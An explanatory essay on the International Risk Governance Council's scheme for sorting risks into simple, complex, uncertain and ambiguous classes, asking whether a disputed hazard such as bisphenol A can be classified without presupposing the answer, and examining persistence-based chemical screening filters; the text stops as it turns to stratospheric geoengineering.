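# Whether a contested risk can be assigned a governance class before the dispute is settled

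## The four classes of risk and what each one triggers

Risk governance means identifying, assessing and handling hazards when many institutions, and people with different values, have a say in the outcome. Some schemes sort risks into classes, which officials use to decide how to study a risk, whom to consult and how cautious the rules will be. Choosing a class is fairly easy when experts agree about the hazard, but someone still has to choose when they disagree, and it is not obvious that this can be done without taking a side.

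Bisphenol A, an ingredient of hard plastics and food-can linings, is one example. In April 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut its tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can take in every day for life without appreciable harm, from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) formally disagreed, as did Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), whose own limit of 200 nanograms is 1,000 times higher than EFSA's, according to BeverageDaily's *‘Bisphenol A in food is a health risk’* (2023). Whether there is a problem depends on which limit is right. The Food Packaging Forum's *EFSA: Dietary exposure to BPA is unsafe* (2023) reports that EFSA found people in every age group exceeding its limit by 100 to 1,000 times. That is very roughly 20 to 200 nanograms per kilogram a day, which is at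 or below the German limit.

EFSA relied on a rise in one type of immune cell in the offspring of mice that had received bisphenol A during pregnancy and nursing. BfR replies in *Bisphenol A in everyday products* that it is unclear whether this change harms the mice, and that the result may not carry over to humans. EMA's objections, which BfR describes as essentially the same as its own, also concerned method. COT, a British advisory committee on toxicity, lists among them the definition of an adverse effect and the choice between regulating on an intermediate sign and regulating on the final harm. The agencies set out their differences in joint documents for the European Commission. The Commission could then ask for more toxicology, restrict the chemical in the meantime, or open the question to a wider public debate. Each of these is the standard response to a different kind of risk.

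### Three tests, four classes

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent non-profit organisation, published a scheme for assigning risks to governance classes in 2005. A team of risk experts led by the sociologist Ortwin Renn wrote it. Under the scheme, a risk's class depends on how hard it is to establish that the hazard causes the harm, and how reliable that causal link is once someone has drawn it. It also depends on how much controversy there is over what the risk means for the people it affects or over the values that should govern the response.

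A risk that raises none of these difficulties is a simple risk. Its causes and probabilities are well understood, and its handling is not controversial. The revised introduction to the scheme, IRGC (2017), gives the example of car and plane accidents, where the case for compulsory seat belts and flight recorders is straightforward.

A complex risk is one whose causal links are hard to identify and quantify, though experts can in principle do both. IRGC's example is the breakdown of interconnected infrastructure such as a large electricity grid. Hospitals need power and power stations need fuel, so a failure in one system can spread to the others before anyone has traced where it began. *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006) lists the usual sources of the difficulty: interacting causes, feedback loops, long delays before harm appears, and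 differences between the individuals exposed.

A risk is uncertain when too little is known to estimate its probabilities reliably. IRGC's examples are biotechnology and the release of new organisms into the open environment before anyone has fully assessed their possible effects. Uncertainty often comes from complexity that science has not resolved, but Klinke and Renn note that even a simple causal relation can be highly uncertain if the data are missing or the effect is random by nature.

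A risk is ambiguous when people hold differing views, each regarded as legitimate, about what the evidence means or what is tolerable. IRGC's example is genetically modified crops in Europe, where industry promoted the benefits and much of the public distrusted the evidence companies produced to register their products. Ambiguity is interpretative when people disagree about what the evidence shows, as with very low doses of radiation, and normative when they disagree about what people should have to tolerate, as with passive smoking.

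The uncertain and ambiguous classes are less clearly separated than these definitions suggest. Klinke and Renn use "ambiguity" only for differing but legitimate interpretations of the same data, and they think most scientific disputes about risk are of this kind. For example, hardly anyone contests emission figures, but people disagree about whether emissions of that size are a serious threat. Bisphenol A fits this description only in part, since EMA and EFSA also differ over method. IRGC's 2017 wording is looser, tracing ambiguity to divergent perspectives on the risk, "including the likelihood and severity of potential adverse outcomes". Read literally, that would make a dispute over probabilities alone a case of ambiguity, even where it stems from a lack of data.

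### From class to procedure

Each class has its own strategy, tools and participants. Each row of the table after the first includes the participants from the row above and adds another group.

| Class | Management strategy | Typical instruments | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Routine: apply or introduce an ordinary rule | Laws and standards; risk-benefit analysis; comparison with similar risks | Regulators and industry experts |
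| Complex | Act on the best scientific estimate and make safeguards robust | Scientific models; extended risk assessment; numerical safety goals; cost-effectiveness analysis | The above, plus outside scientists |
| Uncertain | Precaution and resilience | Containment; monitoring; substitution; diversification; reversible decisions | The above, plus affected stakeholders |
| Ambiguous | Discourse: work towards mutual understanding or a fair way to decide | Citizen panels; consensus conferences; public advisory committees | The above, plus civil society |

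Robustness, in IRGC's usage, is the ability of a safeguard to hold up under events that nobody fully anticipated. Resilience is the ability of the thing at risk, such as a city, a food supply or a power network, to keep or recover its basic functions after a shock. Precaution means acting on the source of the hazard by limiting exposure and avoiding irreversible steps.

The classes also call for different kinds of discussion. For a complex risk, experts debate cause and effect to reach the most accurate estimate they can. Under the scheme, public concerns have little role at that stage unless they help clarify the causes. For an uncertain risk, participants negotiate a margin of safety based on how much extra danger potential victims would tolerate and how much potential beneficiaries would pay to reduce it. For an ambiguous risk, participants reconsider how the problem is framed. People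 who object to a "smart city", for instance, may care less about network failures than about having officials and software steer their choices, and a more reliable network would not address that concern.

Most risks combine several features. Passive smoking has fairly clear causes and solid data, and people still disagree strongly about it. Nuclear power is high on complexity and ambiguity and relatively low on uncertainty. IRGC advises decision-makers to go by the dominant characteristic. A later refinement of the scheme adds something closer to an order of precedence:

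- High ambiguity puts a risk on the discourse route, however much or little uncertainty comes with it.
- High uncertainty with low ambiguity leads to precaution, unless further research can shrink the uncertainty, in which case the risk goes back to the experts as a complex one.
- High complexity, with little uncertainty or ambiguity, leaves the matter with the experts.

IRGC also warns that a risk's characteristics can change over time, so a class that was correct at the start of a long process may be wrong by the end.

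### The order of the steps, and where severity comes in

In pre-assessment, the first step, officials and stakeholders frame the problem, and screening determines how the risk will be assessed. The next step, appraisal, is the full study of the risk and of people's concerns about it. Officials then characterise what they have learned. IRGC's 2017 text places the naming of the class at this step, although screening already requires some working idea of it. Under the 2005 scheme, a screening board of assessors, managers and stakeholders would make that early assignment. Next, officials evaluate whether the risk is acceptable, tolerable with safeguards, or intolerable. The last step, management, is choosing and carrying out measures. IRGC wants communication and stakeholder engagement throughout.

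IRGC's example from the North Sea suggests that studying people's concerns as part of the appraisal may have practical value. Regulators ignored early signs of low herring stocks, the stocks collapsed in 1975, and the fishery closed until 1981. When the warning signs returned in 1995, regulators combined the biology with an assessment of what fishermen and industry feared from a second collapse, and involved them in the decision to impose quotas. The fishermen took short-term losses, and by 2003 the stock had recovered without a closure. We can't tell from one fishery how much of the recovery came from the consultation and how much from acting quickly.

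The four classes are based on how much is known about a risk and how far people agree about it, not on how severe it is. Car accidents claim many victims but count as a simple risk. Klinke and Renn give the opposite example of pesticide residues in food, where most analysts consider the danger to health extremely low but many people demand strict rules. That risk is classed as ambiguous, so the IRGC scheme calls for far more public involvement than it does for road safety.

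An older scheme, from the German Advisory Council on Global Change's 1998 annual report, instead grouped risks largely by damage and probability and named the groups after figures from Greek myth. A "Sword of Damocles" was a potential disaster of very low probability, such as a dam failure. A "Cyclops" could do large, known damage but had an uncertain probability, as earthquakes do. The council classed climate change as a "Cassandra", a harm that was large and likely but so slow to arrive that nobody wanted to acknowledge it. An official needs a view of how much harm a hazard could do before placing it in one of these groups.

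IRGC defers most of that judgement to the evaluation step, where officials plot the probability of an event against the extent of its consequences. People who agree on a risk's profile can still disagree at this step. Most experts see nuclear accidents as improbable and potentially devastating, yet after the Fukushima accident of 2011 some countries began to phase out their reactors while others continued to support new ones. But some of the judgement is needed earlier, because IRGC says regulators must consider precaution when an activity is highly uncertain *and* its consequences could be very serious. An official who classifies a risk as "uncertain" therefore still needs some idea of how bad the worst outcome might be before applying the table's third row.

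### What hangs on the label

The label shifts the burden of proof. If regulators treat a hazard as complex, the people who want a restriction need a causal estimate, and their case is weak until experts produce one. If regulators treat the same hazard as uncertain, the missing estimate becomes a reason for caution, and the people who want to go ahead have to show that exposure is limited or that the step is reversible. The shift has limits. In a 2010 policy brief on synthetic biology, IRGC argued that regulators should not simply prohibit or restrict every development that involves uncertainty, and should also weigh the potential benefits.

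A risk's class also affects how long a decision takes and who gets to speak. An agency can make a routine rule with its usual advisers, but a citizen panel needs recruiting, briefing and time to argue. IRGC warns of "paralysis by analysis", the inertia that sets in when a process includes too many people for the problem. It also warns against using a narrow process for an ambiguous risk, which shuts out people whose values are in dispute. Both mistakes come from misjudging a risk's mix of complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity, and so assigning it the wrong class.

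The message to the public also depends on the risk's class. Six days before an earthquake struck the Italian town of L'Aquila in 2009, members of a national risk commission met local officials to discuss weeks of minor tremors. By IRGC's account, the scientists explained how uncertain the evidence was. The authorities then urged residents to stay calm and told them that the scientists did not think a major earthquake was impending. In the scheme's terms, the authorities presented an uncertain risk as a simple one. A court convicted the commission's members of manslaughter, and an appeals court later cleared the scientists.

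The agencies in the bisphenol A dispute do not use IRGC's classes, but each class would call for a different response. If they classed the chemical as a complex risk, they would send it back to toxicologists to find out whether the rise in immune cells does any harm. If they classed it as uncertain, it would be a candidate for substitution now, with the research to follow. If they classed it as ambiguous, they would consult consumer groups, manufacturers and anyone else with a stake in how much proof of harm a food regulator should require. BeverageDaily reports that the trade association Plastics Europe has already complained about EFSA's "controversial" approach and about how little weight the diverging views received. A maker of can linings could probably tolerate several more years of toxicology, but it would lose the product if the chemical had to be substituted.

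## Why sorting a disputed risk can presuppose the disputed answer

The European Commission would have to choose a class for bisphenol A while its agencies still disagreed about the evidence. That is awkward, because the classes are partly descriptions of the state of the evidence. The difficulty can take the form of a short argument:

1. A risk's class fixes the method by which officials will assess it.
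2. The class depends on how well people understand the risk.
3. How well people understand the risk is what the experts dispute.
4. So an official who chooses a class before the assessment takes a side in the dispute.

Each of the three premises is true of some risks and false or only partly true of others. If all three were true of every contested risk, nobody could apply the scheme neutrally to the risks that need it most.

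### How much the class fixes

An early version of the scheme, in *The precautionary principle* (Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold, 2004), ties method to class especially tightly. Officials screen a threat first, and the result determines how it is appraised. If they find the threat scientifically uncertain, they must replace ordinary risk assessment with a "precautionary appraisal", which compares the product with its alternatives, considers benefits as well as harms over the whole life cycle, and puts the burden of persuasion on the product's proponents. If they find it routine, the agency's own staff work from probabilities and magnitudes, with a presumption in favour of approval.

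The two procedures collect different evidence. Staff who handle a routine threat will estimate the expected harm and may never ask whether a safer substitute exists, while people conducting a precautionary appraisal will compare substitutes and may never estimate the harm. A manufacturer who believes the harm is small and measurable would much prefer the routine procedure. *Conceptualizing social risk in relation to climate change and assisted ecosystem adaptation*, which applies IRGC's four types to deliberate interventions in ecosystems, also links the kind of risk to the approach needed to characterise it, as well as to manage it.

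Still, assigning a risk to a class leaves many decisions open. Renn and colleagues let officials send different aspects of one threat to different kinds of appraisal in parallel. They also say that precautionary appraisal, public discourse and extended expert assessment do not commit anyone to a particular measure. An official who calls bisphenol A uncertain has taken a position on how to study it and who has to persuade whom, but has not banned it.

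Assigning a class comes much closer to deciding the dispute at the two ends of the scale, where a routine threat carries a presumption of approval and a definitely serious threat carries a presumption of prevention. Parallel treatment does not help much there, because a company cannot have a presumption of approval and also bear the burden of persuasion for the same use of the same chemical.

### What the experts have to disagree about

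Some classes do not depend on how well anyone understands the hazard. An official can see that people disagree about whether bars should allow smoking without deciding who is right. Renn and Klinke (2013), in *A Framework of Adaptive Risk Governance for Urban Planning*, give the example of a building code in an earthquake zone, where everyone may accept the same probabilistic model and still disagree about whether the code should protect against the strongest earthquake of the last 300 years or of the last 400. An official can call this a dispute about values without favouring either group.

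The same paper also lists earthquakes among its examples of high uncertainty. Both descriptions can be right, because engineers can model how often strong earthquakes occur over centuries, but nobody can say when the next one will come. So an official has to decide which question to ask about a hazard before classifying it, and people in a dispute often want to ask different ones.

When a dispute is about facts, whether classifying the risk presupposes an answer depends largely on which facts are disputed. Suppose one toxicologist thinks there is a 5% chance that a new solvent damages the liver at ordinary exposures, and another thinks the chance is 60%. Both say they are guessing, because nobody has tested the solvent for longer than a few weeks. They disagree about the danger but agree about how little is known, so both can accept the class "uncertain".

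Suppose the toxicologist with the lower figure thinks short tests are adequate for this family of solvents. She would say the risk is understood well enough to assess in the usual way, so an official who classes it as uncertain has to assume she is wrong. The argument therefore applies when experts disagree about how much they know, but not necessarily when they disagree only about what will happen.

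Bisphenol A is one of the harder cases. EFSA considered a rise in immune cells in mice strong enough evidence to set a daily limit, while BfR thinks it is unclear whether the change harms the mice. An official deciding whether this evidence makes the chemical uncertain has to accept one agency's reading of the mouse study. Accepting BfR's reading means calling the chemical uncertain, which could lead to a stricter procedure than BfR would want. Its doubts support a looser limit, but the four-class scheme treats doubt about the evidence as a reason for precaution.

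IRGC's 2017 definition describes uncertainty as the level of confidence that analysts attach to an assessment of a specific risk. If analysts at two agencies have different levels of confidence, somebody still has to decide whose confidence counts before the risk can be sorted.

Screening also rests on assumptions about what to protect, which significance levels to use and which endpoints to study, as Renn and colleagues acknowledge. They treat it as the first main opportunity for outsiders to take part. An endpoint is the effect that assessors look for, such as a tumour or a change in a cell count. The dispute over EFSA's limit for bisphenol A is partly about whether to regulate on an intermediate sign or on the final harm. Fixing the endpoint during screening would settle much of that question before the appraisal began.

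### Before the assessment or after it

One could avoid this problem by choosing the class after the evidence is in. IRGC has moved in that direction since its 2005 white paper, whose main text Renn (2008) reprinted and which allocates risks to classes before assessment starts. The white paper acknowledges that people may contest the allocation and therefore assigns it to a mixed screening board.

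Officials have a good practical reason to sort a risk early. The class is supposed to guide assessors' choice of methods and whom to involve, so it is of little use to them once they have finished. But early on, officials may have only a few warnings and a handful of studies. IRGC's own questions for a scientific assessment include how reliable the probability estimates are and how much uncertainty prevails. Officials who sort a risk before the assessment have to answer those questions with less information than the assessors will have.

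In the 2017 revision, officials name the class after the appraisal, when they have far more information. By then, however, the assessors have already chosen their methods, so the class cannot guide those choices. IRGC describes pre-assessment as the baseline for how a risk is assessed, and it includes several choices of method in that stage: which established tools can be used, whether the risk needs new research protocols, and which scientific conventions will apply.

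The 2017 text does not quite resolve this. It derives the class from the appraisal, but the next paragraph adds that complex, uncertain and ambiguous risks "require a different approach to risk assessment". Assessors who learned the class only after the appraisal would have to redo some of their work to follow that advice.

Sorting a risk late also lets the study method influence its class. If toxicologists begin with a standard dose-response study, which measures how an effect changes with the amount received, they will get a curve and a margin of error. The risk will then look complex, meaning that experts can quantify it with enough work. The study may have missed something it was not designed to detect, and the margin of error will not show this.

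IRGC has a partial safeguard because every appraisal includes a concern assessment, a study of what people fear or value about the hazard. This will provide some evidence of ambiguity whatever the toxicologists do. The boundary between complex and uncertain risks is less well protected. Assessors are supposed to report how confident they are in the assessment, but they are judging methods that they, or the officials who commissioned them, chose.

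A charitable reading is that officials should make a rough guess early and confirm or change it later. The 2017 diagram does keep a screening step in pre-assessment, although the text says little about what screening should decide. On this reading, neither date is wrong in itself, as long as officials are free to overturn the early guess later.

### What counts as ambiguity

Officials also need to know what the classes mean, and the definition of ambiguity has changed several times. In 2004, Renn and colleagues defined it as variation in legitimate interpretations of the same observations. They expressly excluded differences over "methodology, measurements or dose-response functions", which left only differences over what the findings mean for health, the environment and management.

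The boundary is not firm even within that paper. The paper later describes ambiguity as contested views about how desirable or severe a hazard is, and it counts significant institutional conflict among the signs of ambiguity. A dispute between EFSA and EMA about method falls outside the paper's definition but looks very much like institutional conflict.

Renn and Klinke's 2013 paper still ties ambiguity to identical data but explicitly includes dissent among experts. Its example is whether a result shows an adverse or a non-adverse effect, which is what EFSA and BfR disagree about in the mouse study. Others have used "ambiguity" to mean that there are several legitimate views on how to evaluate outcomes and whether they are tolerable. The 2017 revision extends the term to differing perspectives on likelihood and severity.

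These differences affect how an ordinary dispute about a probability is treated. Suppose two teams of engineers estimate the yearly chance of a serious fire at a new type of battery store. One team estimates 1 in 10,000. The other estimates 1 in 50 because it distrusts the manufacturer's tests, which used single cells rather than whole racks. The table applies three of the definitions to this dispute.

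| Definition | What people disagree about when a risk is ambiguous | Probable class of the battery dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Renn and colleagues, 2004 | What the same findings mean for health, the environment or management | Uncertain, or complex if further expert work could settle it |
| Renn and Klinke, 2013 | How to interpret the same data, or what is tolerable | Ambiguous if both teams are interpreting the same tests; otherwise uncertain or complex |
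| IRGC, 2017 | The risk itself, including its likelihood and severity | Ambiguous |

The batteries are the same in every row. Under the 2004 definition, the dispute would go to outside engineers, or to a negotiation with the manufacturer, the fire service and other stakeholders. Under the 2017 wording, it could go to a citizen panel, whose members would have to discuss a disagreement about cell tests.

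The choice of definition matters more because the 2013 paper gives ambiguity precedence over uncertainty, as described earlier. If an official combined that rule with the 2017 definition, almost any serious dispute about a probability would go to the public. The uncertain class would then contain mainly risks where experts agree that they do not know the answer. IRGC does not propose this combination, but an official could easily use both documents because they belong to the same family.

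The same label can also lead to different procedures. Renn and Klinke say that when people agree on values and thresholds and only the evidence is ambiguous, the judgement is best left to those with the most expertise. For management, however, they want stakeholders and the concerned public to reach a collective understanding of interpretative ambiguity. Perhaps they mean different stages of the process, but an official with a disputed mouse study could cite either passage.

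Their examples show how little separates interpretative ambiguity from uncertainty. They list low-dose radiation under interpretative ambiguity, and the possible health effects of mass pollutants below the threshold of statistical significance under uncertainty. In both cases, any harm may be too small for studies to detect reliably. Bisphenol A would fit on either list.

Genetically modified crops show a similar mismatch between class and response. IRGC uses them as its main example of ambiguity, yet reports that the European Commission initially ruled that they needed a precautionary approach, which is the scheme's response to uncertainty. The EU directive that gave member states the power to restrict or prohibit growing authorised crops on their own territory came only in 2015. The case suggests that knowing a risk was ambiguous was not enough to predict how officials would handle it,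 though the Commission may have chosen correctly, since the crops raised questions of both uncertainty and ambiguity.

### Ideal types

Critics noticed early on that real risks fit the classes poorly. *Synopsis of Critical Comments on the IRGC Risk Governance Framework* (Renn and Jäger, 2008) collects informal comments from as many as 42 people. In 2005 Marjolein van Asselt, a Dutch scholar of risk governance who later worked with Renn on changes to the framework, criticised the scheme as too rigid. IRGC replied that the classes are ideal types. An ideal type is a simplified case that people compare real cases with, as economists compare real markets with perfect competition, without expecting an exact match.

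This is a fair answer to the complaint that no risk is purely complex or purely ambiguous, but it is less helpful to an official who has to act during a dispute. The official has to judge how closely the risk resembles each pure case, and experts who disagree about how much is known will disagree about the resemblance too.

Procedures are also harder to mix than characteristics. A risk can be somewhat ambiguous, but an agency either convenes a citizen panel or does not. The agency can compromise to some extent by adjusting the size of the panel and the strength of the evidence it demands from a manufacturer, but it still has to decide who loses if the evidence remains inconclusive.

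### When a wrong first guess can be corrected

An early classification can still be reasonable, because people usually start an inquiry with some idea of what they are dealing with, and the inquiry then corrects it. A doctor who suspects a broken wrist orders an X-ray. The guess determines the test, but the test can still show that the bone is intact. If a doctor instead decides that a patient's chest pain is only anxiety and sends him home without testing his heart, nothing in the chosen treatment is likely to correct that guess.

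A provisional risk class does little damage to the inquiry if the governance route it leads to can produce evidence against the class, which can then be revised. It is much more dangerous if the route produces only evidence that fits the class, because the reasoning is then viciously circular.

Expert assessment of a complex risk meets this standard fairly well. Renn and Klinke note that deliberation among experts may reveal more uncertainty and ambiguity than the initial appraisers anticipated. If toxicologists pool their data and their estimates still differ a thousandfold, that is some evidence that the risk was not merely complex. Renn and colleagues also allow officials to reassign a threat when uncertainty or ambiguity turns up partway through an appraisal.

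A risk can also be moved back from uncertain to complex, but this is less certain to happen. Precautionary appraisal in the 2004 version does not rely on probabilistic techniques, so unless somebody also pays for further research, people may never find out that a reliable estimate was possible all along. Companies that want the restriction lifted have a reason to pay, but the public may then distrust the results, as happened in Europe with genetically modified crops.

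Mistakes are hardest to detect at the extremes. Under the 2004 procedure, officials who judge a threat definitely serious do not have to characterise it much further. They apply preventive measures unless they find countervailing justifications or an overriding social need. A harmless chemical labelled this way by mistake could keep the label for a long time, because officials looking for a social need would not find out that it was harmless.

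For a routine risk, the main check is monitoring, which Renn and Klinke recommend as reassurance against unexpected consequences. Monitoring works well for a face cream that causes a rash within days, but badly for a cancer that takes twenty years to appear or for a single very large accident. In those cases, officials may not learn that they chose the wrong class until the harm they were trying to prevent has occurred.

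Philosophers call the general difficulty the problem of the criterion, which Roderick Chisholm set out in a 1973 lecture. We seem to need a criterion to tell which of our beliefs count as knowledge, but we also seem to need to know which beliefs count as knowledge before we can tell whether a criterion is any good. The official faces the same difficulty, because recognising a well-understood risk requires a test of understanding, and checking the test requires some risks already known to be well understood.

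Chisholm preferred to start from particular cases that he took to be knowledge, and he admitted that this begged the question. Regulators can also start from cases, as Renn and colleagues did when they tuned a screen for new chemicals using substances with known environmental records. But this works only if both sides accept the old cases as a fair comparison, and for a new technology they may disagree about whether any old case is comparable.

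Evidence can also fail to settle a dispute because people disagree about whether it counts. The sociologist Harry Collins called one form of this the experimenter's regress. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, but other physicists built detectors that found nothing. They couldn't tell whose detector worked without knowing whether waves of that strength were reaching the Earth, and they couldn't find that out without a working detector.

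One way to break the circle was to feed artificial pulses of known strength into the detectors and see which ones picked them up. This test was independent only for physicists who accepted that the pulses were enough like real gravitational waves. Collins concluded that experiment alone could not end such a dispute. His critics, including the physicist and historian Allan Franklin, replied that calibration and other checks gave physicists good reasons to reject Weber's result.

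Both views imply that a check has more force if the two sides accept it before seeing the result. In the bisphenol A dispute, another study that found the same rise in immune cells would probably change little, because BfR doubts that the rise harms the mice. A study that followed the mice to see whether they became ill would address that doubt, though not BfR's other concern, that the result may not carry over to humans. A finding that the mice stayed healthy would count strongly against EFSA's limit only if EFSA had agreed beforehand that illness, not the cell count, was the right endpoint.

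## Sorting by observable properties of the hazard

Some properties of a hazard are easy to check even when experts disagree about the danger. EFSA and BfR disagree about whether a change in immune cells harms mice, but they would presumably agree about how long bisphenol A lasts in river water. If officials could sort risks by such properties alone, the class would not depend on which experts were right. Renn and colleagues had a similar idea in 2004. They wanted to tie precaution to measurable conditions so that officials could not invoke it arbitrarily, and they tried the idea on real chemicals.

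### Four questions in order

In their model, officials screen a threat by asking four questions in a fixed order. The first "yes" determines the procedure.

1. **Is there definitely a serious threat?** If so, a presumption of prevention applies. The signs include a tendency to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, and also persistence, wide spread and build-up in living things.
2. **Is the threat scientifically uncertain?** If so, it goes to precautionary appraisal. The signs are weak theory, substantial novelty in the product or the way it is made, and models or data that are insufficient or do not fit the case. Any one of them is enough.
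3. **Is the threat complex or large in scale?** If so, outside specialists carry out an extended risk assessment. Officials look for causes that add up over time, and for exposed populations, potential damage or delays above some critical threshold.
4. **Is the threat ambiguous?** If so, it goes to a discursive process with public participation. The signs include perceptions of catastrophe, conflict between institutions, political mobilisation, questions of fairness and heavy news coverage.

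A threat that gets four noes receives a standard risk assessment from the agency's own staff.

The order of the questions affects the outcome. Genetically modified crops raised questions of both uncertainty and ambiguity, so an official who followed the list literally would stop at the second question and choose precautionary appraisal. Under the later rule that gives ambiguity precedence, the same crops would go to public discussion. Renn and colleagues do not insist on a literal reading, and they concede that the four considerations interact and can hardly form separate steps.

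Some of the signs are also much easier to observe than others. Anyone can count newspaper articles or check whether two agencies have issued conflicting opinions, but judging whether a model fits a new product takes expertise, and the experts may well disagree.

### What "definitely" does

Renn and colleagues define "definitely" as "certainly and unambiguously", so a regulator can answer the first question without settling a dispute between experts. Suppose one toxicologist says a food additive causes cancer and another, equally qualified, says it does not. While they disagree, the additive is not *definitely* a serious threat, so the answer is no. The additive then moves on to the second question without having been found safe.

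The same rule applies at the other extreme. Standard assessment, with its presumption of approval, is only for threats that are certainly and unambiguously not serious, not complex and not large in scale. Disputed hazards therefore fall between the extremes, where no procedure commits officials to a particular measure. This removes much of the circularity at the extremes, where it would do the most damage because a wrong label is hardest to correct there.

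One drawback is that people who are right about a danger can lose the preventive route because others disagree with them. This gives manufacturers a motive to prolong the disagreement. RECIPES, an EU-funded research project that published guidance on the precautionary principle in 2022, cites the pesticide DDT as a case where private interests deliberately obstructed scientific certainty. But a manufacturer would gain less from doubt under the 2004 model than under most systems. Doubt about seriousness may spare its product a presumptive ban, but the product is then likely to face precautionary appraisal, where the manufacturer bears the burden of persuasion.

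The second question does not include the word "definitely", so officials have to answer it on its merits. In the solvent dispute, they could avoid deciding how dangerous the solvent is, but to answer this question they would still have to decide whether short tests are adequate.

### Why persistence can stand in for harm

For chemicals, the 2004 project avoided much of this difficulty by giving the first question a numerical answer. Ulrich Müller-Herold of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, one of the model's three authors, explained the reasoning in a paper for *European precautionary practice*, edited by von Moltke and Weill (2004). A chemical can only do harm in a place if it is present there, so the probability of harm is a product of two factors:

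*P*(harm) = *P*(chemical is present) × *P*(harm, given that it is present)

Standard assessment depends heavily on toxicology, which deals with the second factor. But a substance might affect organisms or ecosystems in practically endless ways, and nobody can test them all. The first factor is easier to assess, because chemists can estimate from a substance's physical and chemical properties how long it will last and where it will go.

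Persistence matters because people often discover harm late. If a long-lived compound turns out to be toxic decades after its release, nobody can remove it from the environment, and even an immediate phase-out may come too late for some species. Müller-Herold gives the example of the European otter and PCBs, a group of long-lived industrial chemicals.

Longevity is not enough on its own, because concrete also lasts a long time. Müller-Herold therefore combined it with mobility or a tendency to accumulate in organisms. He also listed plastics among the long-lasting materials that do not by themselves create an unmanageable situation. Plastics are a poor example now that researchers have found tiny plastic particles in Arctic ice and human blood.

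Toxicologists were reluctant to accept this kind of screening. Müller-Herold thought the dispute was partly about which discipline would be in charge, since chemists can measure persistence without consulting a toxicologist. But there is also a substantive objection, because a substance can last for centuries and travel around the world without hurting anything. A regulator who stops it for being persistent and mobile has decided that being unable to undo a possible harm is reason enough to act, and experts who agree on every measurement could still reject that decision.

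### The chemicals test

The project built two filters. The "Pandora" filter combines a chemical's half-life with its spatial range, the typical distance a molecule travels before it breaks down. The bioaccumulation filter combines half-life with the octanol-water partition coefficient, which compares how much of a substance dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, with how much dissolves in water. Chemists use this coefficient, expressed as a base-10 logarithm, to predict how readily a substance will move from water into body fat. A value of 4.3 means that the concentration in octanol is about 20,000 times higher than in water.

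Each property gets a grade of low, medium or high.

| Filter | Property | Low to medium | Medium to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandora | Spatial range | 340 km | 8,600 km |
| Pandora | Half-life | 9 days | 50 days |
| Bioaccumulation | Partition coefficient (log) | 0.75 | 4.3 |
| Bioaccumulation | Half-life | 9 days | 243 days |

The two grades together give a colour. If low counts as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2, a total of 0 or 1 is green, 2 is yellow, and 3 or 4 is red. A red from either filter means that the substance is definitely a serious threat and that regulators should eliminate it, with possible exceptions for lifesaving medicines and for industrial intermediates under extremely strict containment. All other substances go on to normal chemical risk assessment.

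A hypothetical stain repellent has a half-life of 60 days, a range of 5,000 km and a log partition coefficient of 3. In the Pandora filter, its half-life is high and its range is medium, which gives a score of 3, so it is red. In the bioaccumulation filter, both grades are medium, so it is yellow. One red is enough to stop the chemical, although no one has assessed whether it is toxic.

Suppose the manufacturer's chemists put the half-life at 45 days. The Pandora result drops to yellow, and the repellent goes to ordinary assessment instead of being eliminated. The 15-day difference would therefore matter, and the two sides could dispute it because the half-life is calculated, not directly observed. The calculation assumes a simplified Earth in which a chemical spreads quickly between the air, the surface of the sea and the topsoil. Still, they would be arguing about a quantity that further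 laboratory work could determine more precisely.

The project ran the filters on 79 substances. Of these, 35 were the organic chemicals that the United States produces in the largest volumes, which represented substances that pose no large-scale environmental threat. The other 44 came from the lists of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants.

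Of the 35 high-volume chemicals, 30 (86%) got green on both filters, five got one or two yellows, and none got a red. All 44 treaty chemicals got at least one red. Renn and colleagues describe the method as a shortcut to results that had been reached after a long and cumbersome history.

### Fitted to disputes that were already over

Müller-Herold, Morosini and Schucht (2005) explain in *Choosing Chemicals for Precautionary Regulation* that they used known chemicals to set the filters' cut-offs. A search algorithm found the values that best stopped the regulated chemicals while letting the economically important ones through. The project then tested the filters on the same chemicals, so the perfect score is weak evidence that they would sort other chemicals correctly.

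The treaty chemicals differ from the others in how long they last and how they spread. If they had been scattered at random among the others, no choice of cut-offs would have separated the two groups so cleanly. But the test doesn't measure how often the filters would be right about a substance that wasn't used to set them.

It also took the classification of the 79 substances as given. Nobody had to settle a dispute to use the filters, because other people had already settled it. Governments had negotiated over the 44 treaty chemicals, and the project assumed that the 35 high-volume chemicals were harmless on a large scale. Someone who thought that ten of the 35 were slowly ruining the oceans would have wanted different cut-offs or properties.

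As a demonstration, Müller-Herold and colleagues also applied the filters to a group of chemicals outside the reference set. But the result for such a chemical can't be checked until the matter is settled some other way, which may take years. The parties to the Stockholm Convention were still adding substances long after the project set its cut-offs: the insecticide lindane in 2009, the pesticide endosulfan in 2011 and the flame retardant decaBDE in 2017. In the meantime, a harmful substance that the filters rated green would at least go through ordinary risk assessment.

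A proxy can fail when it is applied to a different kind of chemical. The bioaccumulation filter assumes that substances build up in fat, as many older pollutants do. But PFOS, a stain-repellent chemical that the parties restricted in 2009, binds mainly to proteins in the blood and liver, so its behaviour in octanol is a poor guide. A regulator who relied on the fat-based measure would have had no warning that it did not apply, although the Pandora filter might have stopped PFOS anyway because it hardly breaks down.

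Another limit is that both filters would probably let bisphenol A through, because it breaks down fairly quickly in soil and water. People are still continually exposed to it because they take it in with their food every day. The filters detect global, lasting contamination, which is not what EFSA and BfR disagree about.

### Novelty, irreversibility and scale

A new kind of hazard has no settled cases from which to calculate a cut-off, so officials might instead use more general properties. RECIPES found that technologies to which governments had applied the precautionary principle were often novel, tended to affect whole systems, and often had irreversible effects. This list also comes from past cases, in which officials chose precaution whether or not it turned out to be right. RECIPES does not offer the list as a mechanical test, and it advises against fixing rigid thresholds of harm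 completely in advance, because people may discover new forms of harm or new routes of exposure.

How far could two opposed camps agree on these properties? Consider the proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere.

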